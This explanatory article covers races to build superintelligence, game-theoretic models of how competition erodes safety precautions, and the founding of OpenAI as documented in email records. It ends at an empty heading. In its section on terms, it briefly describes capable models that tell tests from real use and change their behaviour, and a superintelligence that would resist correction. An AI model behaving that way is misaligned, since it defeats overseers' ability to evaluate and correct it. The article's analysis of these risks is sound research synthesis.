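# The race to build superintelligence, its effect on AI safety work, and the founding of OpenAI

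## What a race to superintelligence is and why safety work might lose out

A race to superintelligence is a contest among companies, or among states, to be the first to build artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any person in nearly every field. Many researchers worry that the contestants will neglect the work needed to make such a system safe, because that work takes time and a developer that does it may lose to a less careful rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known statement of this worry in 2014, and it troubled the people who founded OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a year later.

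### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Building it is the stated goal of OpenAI and its main rivals. Writers set the threshold differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets it at the level of the most competent humans and cites a few researchers who believe that AI has already passed it. Superintelligence is the stage beyond AGI, and it may follow quickly because AI that can do AI research can help design its own successors, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. The paper describes the work that AI coding agents now do for AI engineers as arguably an early form of this loop.

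Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. In training, developers reward a system for behaviour that looks right to them, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and a capable system may find ways to get it that nobody intended. Good behaviour in training doesn't show that a system has the intended goal, since many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Rendall and colleagues add that the most capable existing models can often tell a test from real use and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. With a superintelligence, an alignment mistake might be impossible to correct, because the system would have reason to resist correction and the ability to succeed.

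Besides alignment research, safety work includes testing for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse, and security to prevent the theft of trained models. Capability work, by contrast, makes a model able to do more.

### What safety work costs

Safety work and capabilities work compete for time, chips and researchers. While a company spends a month testing a finished model for dangerous behaviour, a competitor can release its own. Chips that run alignment experiments aren't training the next model, and the few people who can do frontier research can't do both jobs at once. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* treats the choice as a division of scarce resources, in which speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first but leaves less for safety. Some writers call the delay from safety work an "alignment tax", a term that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies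 to safety testing.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubted early on that the trade-off is so simple. In comments for *Superintelligence 28*, a post in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he pointed out that customers might reward careful companies, and that AI which works closely with people might have to be safe to be useful. That is plausible for a good part of alignment research, since a model that does what its user asks will sell better than one that doesn't. It is much less plausible for precautions against a rare catastrophe, because customers can't see them and a rival can skip them without losing sales.

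### What the winner is supposed to get

People who speak of a race assume that whoever finishes first gains a large and lasting advantage. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources big enough to allow complete world domination.

Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, including the atomic bomb and the first satellite, and found that the runner-up trailed by one to 60 months. A gap of that size becomes decisive only if progress speeds up sharply near the end. In Bostrom's illustration, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to get from there to superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would therefore reach superintelligence three months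 before its rival reached the point of self-improvement. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner (2024) uses the Gulf War to illustrate what a lead might mean in war. There, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years routed the world's fourth-largest army.

Whether progress would speed up so abruptly is disputed. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another post from the reading group, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could give one project a decisive lead, but without such change he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. He noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times as productive and still account for only a modest fraction of world output. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in Brundage's *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of Bostrom's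 book, argued that intelligence is a name for many separate skills, so no single project could improve all of them much faster than the rest of the world could.

The assumption that the winner would gain an advantage also depends on the winner controlling what it has built. Keep the Future Human, a website that argues against building AGI, disputes this. It argues that a state that wins the race may gain no power because it does not control the system.

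### Three kinds of competition

People use the word "race" for at least three situations, and the case for hurrying differs between them.

Ordinary commercial competition has no fixed end. Several companies can prosper in one market, and a company that comes second this year can recover next year. Being early still has advantages, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists market share, the best staff and data, and influence over industry standards among them. These alone may be enough to make a company shorten its testing.

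In a race to be first, the prize goes to whoever reaches a particular point before the others. A patent contest is a familiar example, though the loser usually survives to compete for something else. People who describe AGI as this kind of race think the loser would not survive, or would survive only on the winner's terms.

A military arms race is a contest between states, each trying to have the stronger forces, and it may go on indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race between the United States and China would encourage both to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and that uncertainty about who was ahead could make either side quicker to strike in a crisis. Such a race is also harder to regulate than one between companies, because there is no authority above states to impose the same safety rules on all of them, as a government can for the companies in its territory.

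The three kinds of race overlap in practice. A company can sell subscriptions, try to reach AGI before its competitors and supply its country's armed forces in the same year. But arguments often slide from one kind to another. Writers for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, object to officials' talk of "winning the race" against another country. They argue that stopping the loser from building its own AI would mean permanently subordinating it by force or the threat of force, which is far from what the phrase suggests.

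A writer at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also distinguishes between people who are racing and incentives that really have the structure of a race. People can race by mistake. Bostrom gives the example of the atomic bomb, which the Allies hurried to build because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to having one. The distinction matters because people use "we have to win" to justify putting others at risk and not trying to negotiate, and it is a good reason only if the incentives are what the racers think they are.

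### An example with two labs

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how two sensible developers can end up taking a risk that neither wants. Two labs are each trying to build the first superintelligence, and each must decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to be careful or to hurry. Winning with a safe system is worth 100, while losing is worth 0, as is a disaster. A careful winner's system has a 90% chance of being safe, and a hurried winner's has a 60% chance. If both labs make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one hurries, it has a 90% chance of winning.

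A lab's expected payoff is its chance of winning, times the chance that its system is safe, times 100:

- Both careful: 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45 for each lab.
- Both hurried: 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30 for each lab.
- One hurried, one careful: 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54 for the hurried lab, and 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 for the careful one.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 9, B gets 54 |
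| **Lab A hurries** | A gets 54, B gets 9 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 45 by being careful and 54 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 9 by being careful and 30 by hurrying. So A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore hurry, each gets 30 instead of the 45 it would get if both were careful, and the risk of disaster rises from 10% to 40%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

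In this example, a lab with no competitor would choose to be careful, since that is worth 90 to it and hurrying only 60, so neither lab is reckless by temperament. The table leaves out the losses of everyone outside the two labs, who would share in the disaster without having had a say in the choice.

The result depends on the numbers. Suppose hurrying adds less speed, so that a hurried lab beats a careful one only seven times in ten. A lab with a careful rival then gets 45 by being careful and 42 by hurrying, but with a hurried rival it still does better by hurrying, 30 to 27. Each lab now does best by copying the other, so both might stay careful if each could believe the other's promise to do so.

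Making defeat less bad has the same effect. If losing to a safe rival were worth 50 instead of 0, two careful labs would get 67.5 each, and a lab that hurried against a careful rival would get only 58.5. Against a hurried rival, a lab would still do better by hurrying, getting 45 instead of 36. Much of the pressure to hurry in the original table therefore comes from assuming that second place is worthless, which is the first-mover assumption expressed as a number.

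For this reason, the label "prisoner's dilemma" is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that the case for racing has this form but reject the payoffs. They think its supporters overestimate what the winner would gain. They also think racing makes the opponent more likely to race too, a possibility the table leaves out because it has each lab choose without knowing the other's choice. Real developers also choose more than once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, and finds that at intermediate levels of danger, both firms racing and both holding back are stable outcomes.

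### Bostrom's warning and the people who founded OpenAI

Bostrom wrote that a race dynamic exists "when one project fears being overtaken by another", and measured its severity by how far competitors put speed before safety. In the book's worst case, which is harsher than the table above, several teams are equally capable, so the one that takes the fewest precautions wins. The only equilibrium (a set of choices no team would want to change on its own) is for every team to spend nothing on safety. Bostrom imagined teams getting there gradually. One that feared falling behind would take a little more risk, and the others would then do the same, which the book calls a "risk-race to the bottom". *Superintelligence 28* fairly points out that a winner has to live with its own system, so many versions of the model would produce some safety, though less than the teams would like. Bostrom had worked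 out such a version with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in *Racing to the precipice* (2013).

Bostrom argued that most of the expected harm from a race comes "from the downgrade of precaution" rather than from fighting between competitors. Rivalry between companies or university teams could therefore be almost as dangerous as rivalry between armies. He proposed that competitors collaborate, ideally starting early, while nobody knew who would be ahead.

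The book reached people who would soon be able to act on it. Its acknowledgments thank Elon Musk for discussions, alongside Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind. Musk recommended the book publicly, and Brundage reports that he gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, including $1.5 million intended for a centre directed by Bostrom. Sam Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic in his blog posts *Machine intelligence* (2015). He described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and thought that a great deal would depend on the first such system. He wanted governments to regulate its development, ideally to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI before the end of 2015.

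People who take the danger of a race seriously disagree about what to do. One answer is to compete in order to raise standards. A company at the frontier, Anthropic being the main example, adopts strong safety practices and hopes that the others will have to match them. Another is to win for the sake of national security. Aschenbrenner, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, argues that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to get safety right. A third is for the competitors to slow down together, which in the example would move both labs from the bottom right of the table to the top left. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A fourth is a worldwide moratorium on developing more capable AI.

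## The argument that racing makes disaster likelier

In the two-lab example, each lab could only be careful or hurry. *Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race in which any number of teams can choose any level of precaution. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, issued it as a short technical report in October 2013, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. Economists and political scientists who model AI races still start from its model.

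### The model

Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, which is its skill at building AI. This is set at random and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then picks a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level alone determines the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 succeeds 80% of the time and causes a disaster 20% of the time.

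A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution always adds one point to a team's score, regardless of μ. If μ is 5, two teams' capabilities usually differ by more than one point, so dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. If μ is close to 0, capability hardly matters and the only equilibrium is for no team to take any precautions, which is the worst case Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*.

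### Two teams that know each other's capability

In the simplest case, there are two teams, and both know exactly how far ahead the leader is. The lead is Δ, and the leader has chosen a safety level of *s*.

1. To overtake, the runner-up needs the higher score, so its own safety has to be below *s* − Δ. It would choose a level only just below, since cutting further adds risk without helping it to win.
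2. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, which is the chance that its AI turns out safe.
3. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*).
4. The runner-up therefore overtakes only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. In the paper's formula, it sets its safety at Δ/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, or at 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derived the same result as a limiting case of a more general model. They also give the runner-up's safety as (1 − *e*) times the leader's. The two scores are then equal, so the leader would lose if it took any further precaution.

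With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. A runner-up that regards defeat as no better than disaster will take any chance of winning, so the leader has to cut its precautions until the runner-up couldn't catch up even by taking none.

With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The runner-up now gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting the leader win. It would get less by overtaking, because that would require a safety level below 0.3. If the leader had chosen 0.8, the runner-up could have overtaken with a safety level of just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by losing. At an enmity of 0.3 or below, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

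### Why more teams, enmity and information add danger

The paper also gives solutions for teams that know less. In one version, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. The teams are then in the same position, so they all choose the same safety level and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. Lower safety also raises the risk of disaster, but only if that team wins, which has a 1/*n* chance. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*), again with an upper limit of 1.

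If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1. Less capable teams therefore take greater risks than more capable ones.

With μ set to 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
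| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity raises the danger under all three conditions, because a team that hates losing gains more from taking a risk to win.

Extra teams add danger in two ways. When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each team in a crowded race is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own recklessness. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger grows as the gap between the best two teams narrows. This gap averages μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. But the paper finds an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks under this condition, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two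 teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

The paper describes as surprising its result that the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that might be well ahead or well behind has less reason to gamble than one that knows it is behind or has a rival close by. At full enmity, knowing everyone's capability is never safer than knowing only one's own, but it is safer in the lower half of the table. The paper says AI research in 2013 was close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Returning to that state would be hard, because companies that sell their models reveal a good deal about their capabilities.

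The information result also assumes that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, so that a team 0.3 ahead on score wins 57% of the time if the race is not very decisive (a setting of 1) and 95% of the time if it is highly decisive (a setting of 10). Luck usually makes the race safer, because cutting corners improves a team's chances less. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6. Secrecy about capabilities would therefore help mainly towards the end of a race, when developers know what it takes to finish and luck matters less.

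### Whether there is a single winner

In the 2013 model, the first AI decides the whole outcome. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, doubted this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They pointed out that companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that several studies found this advantage often outweighs that of being first. They still expected companies to hurry when the gap between them is small, even if the race has no definite end.

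In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, both sides take less care when the loser's precautions also affect the overall risk, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests along the way. This is because each side's precautions slow it down, but it controls only part of the danger. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher, comes to the opposite conclusion. If a loser's misaligned AI can also cause catastrophe, then at high levels of risk each side prefers to stop racing, whatever the other does. The two results differ because the states in the first model can't drop out and can only choose how carefully to race.

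Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which any lab's system can destroy all the labs. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to them, so they are not findings. The model shows that a rule binding all three labs to the pace that is best for them jointly would stretch the 18 months to 69 and cut the risk to about 4%. The contest for first place accounts for about 65% of this difference in risk, and the rest arises because each lab ignores the danger that its speed imposes on the others. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 44%.

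Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace that is best for them collectively if they all published their capability research immediately. This is compatible with the 2013 paper, in which two evenly matched teams take no precautions. Those teams can still pull ahead by cutting corners, whereas under Gan's ideal openness they can't, because everyone immediately gets whatever anyone discovers. Real publication is slower and less complete, so it would remove only some of the incentive to cut corners.

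### Whether safety only costs

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit and brings no benefit before the race ends. Brundage had already pointed out that customer demand gives companies a reason to make safe products, and Askell and colleagues add two more, legal damages and government regulation. They think all three incentives are weaker for AI than in other industries, partly because a company has less reason to prevent harm to people who never bought its product.

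Even so, weak incentives might make the leader safer than they require, provided that they bind both teams. Suppose that customers or regulators keep both teams in the worked example from going below a safety level of 0.5. Without that minimum, at an enmity of 1, the leader cut its safety to 0.3 because its rival might take no precautions. Now the rival can't go below 0.5, so the leader can choose 0.8 and still win, and the risk of disaster drops from 70% to 20%.

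In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many firms there are. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from AGI, and extra resources can reduce the risk because firms spend some of them on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are few competitors.

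### Whether teams choose only once

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculate only where the gradual race to the bottom ends. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race with many rounds, where teams copy whatever has worked for others. Careless teams move faster, for example 1.5 times as fast, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

In a short race for a big prize, two careless teams do better than two careful ones if their extra speed makes up for the setbacks. At that speed, it does when the chance of a setback is below 33%. But carelessness can spread at much higher levels of risk. Against an even mix of careful and careless opponents, a careless team wins sooner and three times as often as a careful one, so careful teams prevail only if the chance of a setback exceeds 78%. Between 33% and 78%, all the teams would be better off careful, but they end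 up careless. This range widens with more competitors.

If the prize is far off and teams depend mainly on what they earn along the way, they usually end up acting cautiously without intervention. Han and colleagues find conditions under which regulators should encourage risk-taking. But they count only the developers' gains and losses, so that advice wouldn't apply to a disaster that harms everyone else.

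The outlook is less pessimistic when developers can watch each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. Stopping ends the danger and lets a firm keep the profits from what it has already built. At some point the risk is high enough that a firm would stop if its rival stood still. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race never goes past that point, because whoever stops there knows that the other will too. But if the firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or have little trust in each other's rationality, both may race on until disaster is certain.

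The 2013 paper warned that a team may cut corners if it knows how capable a rival is. Knowing that a rival has stopped is different, because it lets a team stop too. Even so, detecting a stop faster isn't always better, since it can tempt a firm to wait for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, models firms that can slow down and speed up again as safety research advances. Racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when the risk is high. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The economists don't estimate where real companies fall in this range of risk.

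*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, qualifies the idea that a large lead is safe. It models states that can wait to use a technology until they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, a state that has fallen behind holds back until it catches up. In the model, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, because a desperate state is dangerous even when it is far behind.

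A leader might also try to change the race by promising to be careful. In the worked example with an enmity of 1, if the leader binds itself to complete safety before the runner-up chooses, the runner-up wins with a safety level of just under 0.7, and the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 30%. Everyone outside the race is better off, but the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.3 to zero, so it wouldn't make the promise. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model gives a better result: a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can gain. In Gan's model, labs also respond to a rival's restraint but only partly match it, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

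### Whether teams judge the risk correctly

The teams in the 2013 model know exactly how dangerous their AI is, and in the public version they also know exactly how far apart they are. Mistakes about either can make matters worse. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead but thinks it is only 0.1 ahead would set its safety at 0.1 and run a 90% risk of disaster instead of 70%. If both teams overestimate how well their precautions work, they make the same choices as before, and disaster is more common than either expects.

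Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example of misjudging a rival. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States quickly built up its own force. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had four.

Teams also have to judge how bad a disaster would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that states might stop racing out of self-interest if they believed that losing control of AI would do more harm than winning would do good. They present this as an extension of the 2013 paper, which limited how bad a disaster could be. But the older model already covers this case, because only the relative differences between payoffs matter. If winning is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a disaster −9, the payoffs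 are equivalent to an enmity of 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety.

Their model adds a choice between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, with little uncertainty about the technology, both states race if a disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those thresholds, each prefers to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. A state that pauses can still win, and its system is certain to be safe, so pausing in this model is closer to very careful development than to a moratorium.

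*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has a simpler version of the argument, in which pausing means not building at all. If your rival will hold back, building alone makes sense only if the likely gain outweighs the likely loss. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of one is enough to make holding back the better choice. If it would be 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. How much you would hate to lose affects your choice only if you expect your rival to build.

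By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to wait or deploy, because it appears equally in every player's payoff and so cancels out. The disagreement depends on whether a developer's own choice changes the chance of catastrophe. If a rival is going to build a dangerous system anyway, stopping protects nobody. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda's explanation of why firms would then race even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good: "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." If the rival would stop too, the catastrophe doesn't cancel out, and its size matters a great deal.

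All of these are calculations about rational players. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired up 338 participants, who chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but they raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A setback harmed only that player, so the experiment did not test how people treat a danger to others.

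The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's last move, since players tended to answer an unsafe move with one of their own. The paper takes its title from the finding that falling behind made people reckless, but the evidence for this is weaker. It came from an unplanned analysis, and in the fullest models the effect was statistically significant only when the researchers also accounted for how each player had begun.

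## Why OpenAI was founded

In the models above, the teams are already racing. OpenAI's founders first had to decide, in 2015, whether to add another team. Many of their emails about this decision are public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. Some are court exhibits, and OpenAI published others in its defence. The record is incomplete because each side had reason to choose emails that suited it, and because Musk and Altman also discussed the plan in person and by phone.

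### Google, DeepMind and Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

In January 2014, Google, one of the world's richest companies, bought DeepMind, which was openly trying to build AGI. Musk was a friend of Google's co-founder Larry Page, but they disagreed about where AI would lead. The New York Times described one argument in which Page said that people would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. When Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

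Musk told a jury in April 2026 that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). This explanation is too simple. Musk placed the conversation in 2015, but Walter Isaacson's biography of him puts the quarrel in 2013, before Google owned DeepMind. Altman proposed the new lab, and his first emails about it don't mention Page. Musk also gave the jury a less personal reason. He testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

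### From Altman's email to the launch

Altman wrote to Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015, in a message reproduced in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Internal Tech Emails' collection of court documents. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". Under his proposal, a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, staff would be paid as they would be at a start-up, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

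Even if nobody can stop AI, Altman's argument doesn't show that one more builder would improve the outcome. That depends on whether the newcomer would be more careful than Google and whether its arrival would make Google hurry. Altman addresses neither question in the email. He also doesn't consider whether anyone could slow AI down, though he had called for regulation to do roughly that in his blog posts a few months before.

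Altman's plan of 24 June was more detailed. The mission was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work, governed by a board of five: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman. The foundation would use the technology "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious.

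Altman wanted the researchers' financial rewards to be unrelated to what they built, so that nobody would get rich by finishing sooner. This would have weakened the incentive to rush. But he also suggested waiting until the lab was under way to release a public letter about regulation that he and Musk had been preparing. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

On 20 November Altman proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that the researchers' contracts refer to this rule. The board would consist of Altman, Musk, Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher at Google, and two outsiders elected by the board. The rule was a real constraint, but it covered only releasing a dangerous system, not building one, and most of the people enforcing it would also be running the project. In his reply, Musk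 discussed staff pay and the lab's independence from Y Combinator but didn't mention the rule.

By then the founders were comparing themselves with their competitors. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, hoped the lab would enter the field as "a neutral group" and shift attention to "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk answered that they needed a much bigger figure than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. He gave about $38 million in the first years.

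OpenAI hoped to be neutral, but it was in a bidding war with its main competitor, DeepMind, before it had published anything. On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman wrote that he had just heard DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining OpenAI. He asked whether Musk would object to raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later said that the founding team had accepted salaries of $175,000, and that the day after the launch OpenAI added $100,000 to each and asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers.

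Musk's later emails are more urgent. In February 2016 he guessed that the chance of DeepMind succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That is a sensible rule for a company, but in the 2013 model a front-runner that overestimates its competitors gives up precautions it could have kept.

### The announcement and its two versions

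Brockman and Sutskever signed the announcement (OpenAI, 2015), which described a nonprofit research company that would develop AI for the good of all humanity without needing to make a profit. They wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would arrive, but that when it did, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put "a good outcome for all" before its own interests. OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The funders had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

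The text warns that AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". It does not mention a race, Google, superintelligence, a programme of safety research or the rule on dangerous releases. Its purpose partly explains these omissions. Three days earlier, Musk had told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract talent.

An important word, "safely", appears in early copies of OpenAI's launch announcement but not in the copy now on its website. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, posted the press release on the day of the launch in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). In that copy, the founders say that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". A day later, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website. The copy now on the site has "as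 broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

Versions with and without the word were both circulating within a week of the launch, so the evidence doesn't suggest that OpenAI deleted it years later. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), dated 11 December, has the shorter wording. So do Technology Decisions' *Tech leaders found $1bn OpenAI organisation* and Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog post of 17 December by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. OpenAI may have edited its site just after the launch or sent out two drafts.

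The word "safely" makes danger a limit on how widely to distribute AI, where otherwise the only limit would be what is feasible. The drafts that Musk and Altman exchanged on 8 December also set no limit based on danger. Musk wanted to ensure that the power of digital intelligence "is not overly concentrated", and Altman wrote that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Before publication, somebody removed the language about concentrated power and, in at least one version, added "safely".

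### Two different fears

The fear of an AI race, often given as the reason OpenAI was founded, combines two separate worries. One is that a single company or person would control AGI. The other is that competition would lead developers to neglect safety work, a danger that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled. Even a perfectly careful developer could end up with far too much power, and a race among many careless developers could end in disaster without anyone gaining control.

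The founding documents mostly express the fear about control:

| Document | One company or person controls AGI | Competition squeezes out safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Altman's email, 25 May 2015** | Implied, since he wants someone other than Google to be first | No |
| **Altman's plan, 24 June 2015** | Yes, he prefers the "distributed version" | No, though safety is a requirement |
| **Drafts by Musk and Altman, 8 December 2015** | Yes | No |
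| **Announcement, 11 December 2015** | Partly, in the call for broad distribution | No |
| **Musk on DeepMind, 22 February 2016** | Yes, he fears its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" | No |
| **Musk to an aide, 27 April 2016** | Yes, no "one company or person" should control AI | No |

Musk ended the last of these emails with "That is why we created OpenAI." Sutskever and Brockman gave the same purpose in 2017. During a dispute over control of the company, they told Musk that its goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship".

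Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, so they knew the argument about precautions, and they may well have discussed it. But they didn't use it to explain the new lab. In 2015 the founders were afraid of who would win the race, so they entered it. OpenAI publicly stated the worry about precautions in its 2018 Charter.

These fears conflict in the 2013 model, where enmity, the dread of a rival's victory even if it is a safe one, makes teams take more risks. Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. Someone who believes that has a reason to compete, and to cut corners if competing carefully isn't enough.

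In the founders' defense, a nonprofit that shares its work gives others less to fear if it wins, so it might reduce hostility across the field. Brockman's hope for a neutral group fits this argument. But the argument depends on competitors believing the promise, and DeepMind's reported counteroffers suggest that it saw OpenAI as an ordinary rival hiring away scarce talent.

### Many systems that check one another

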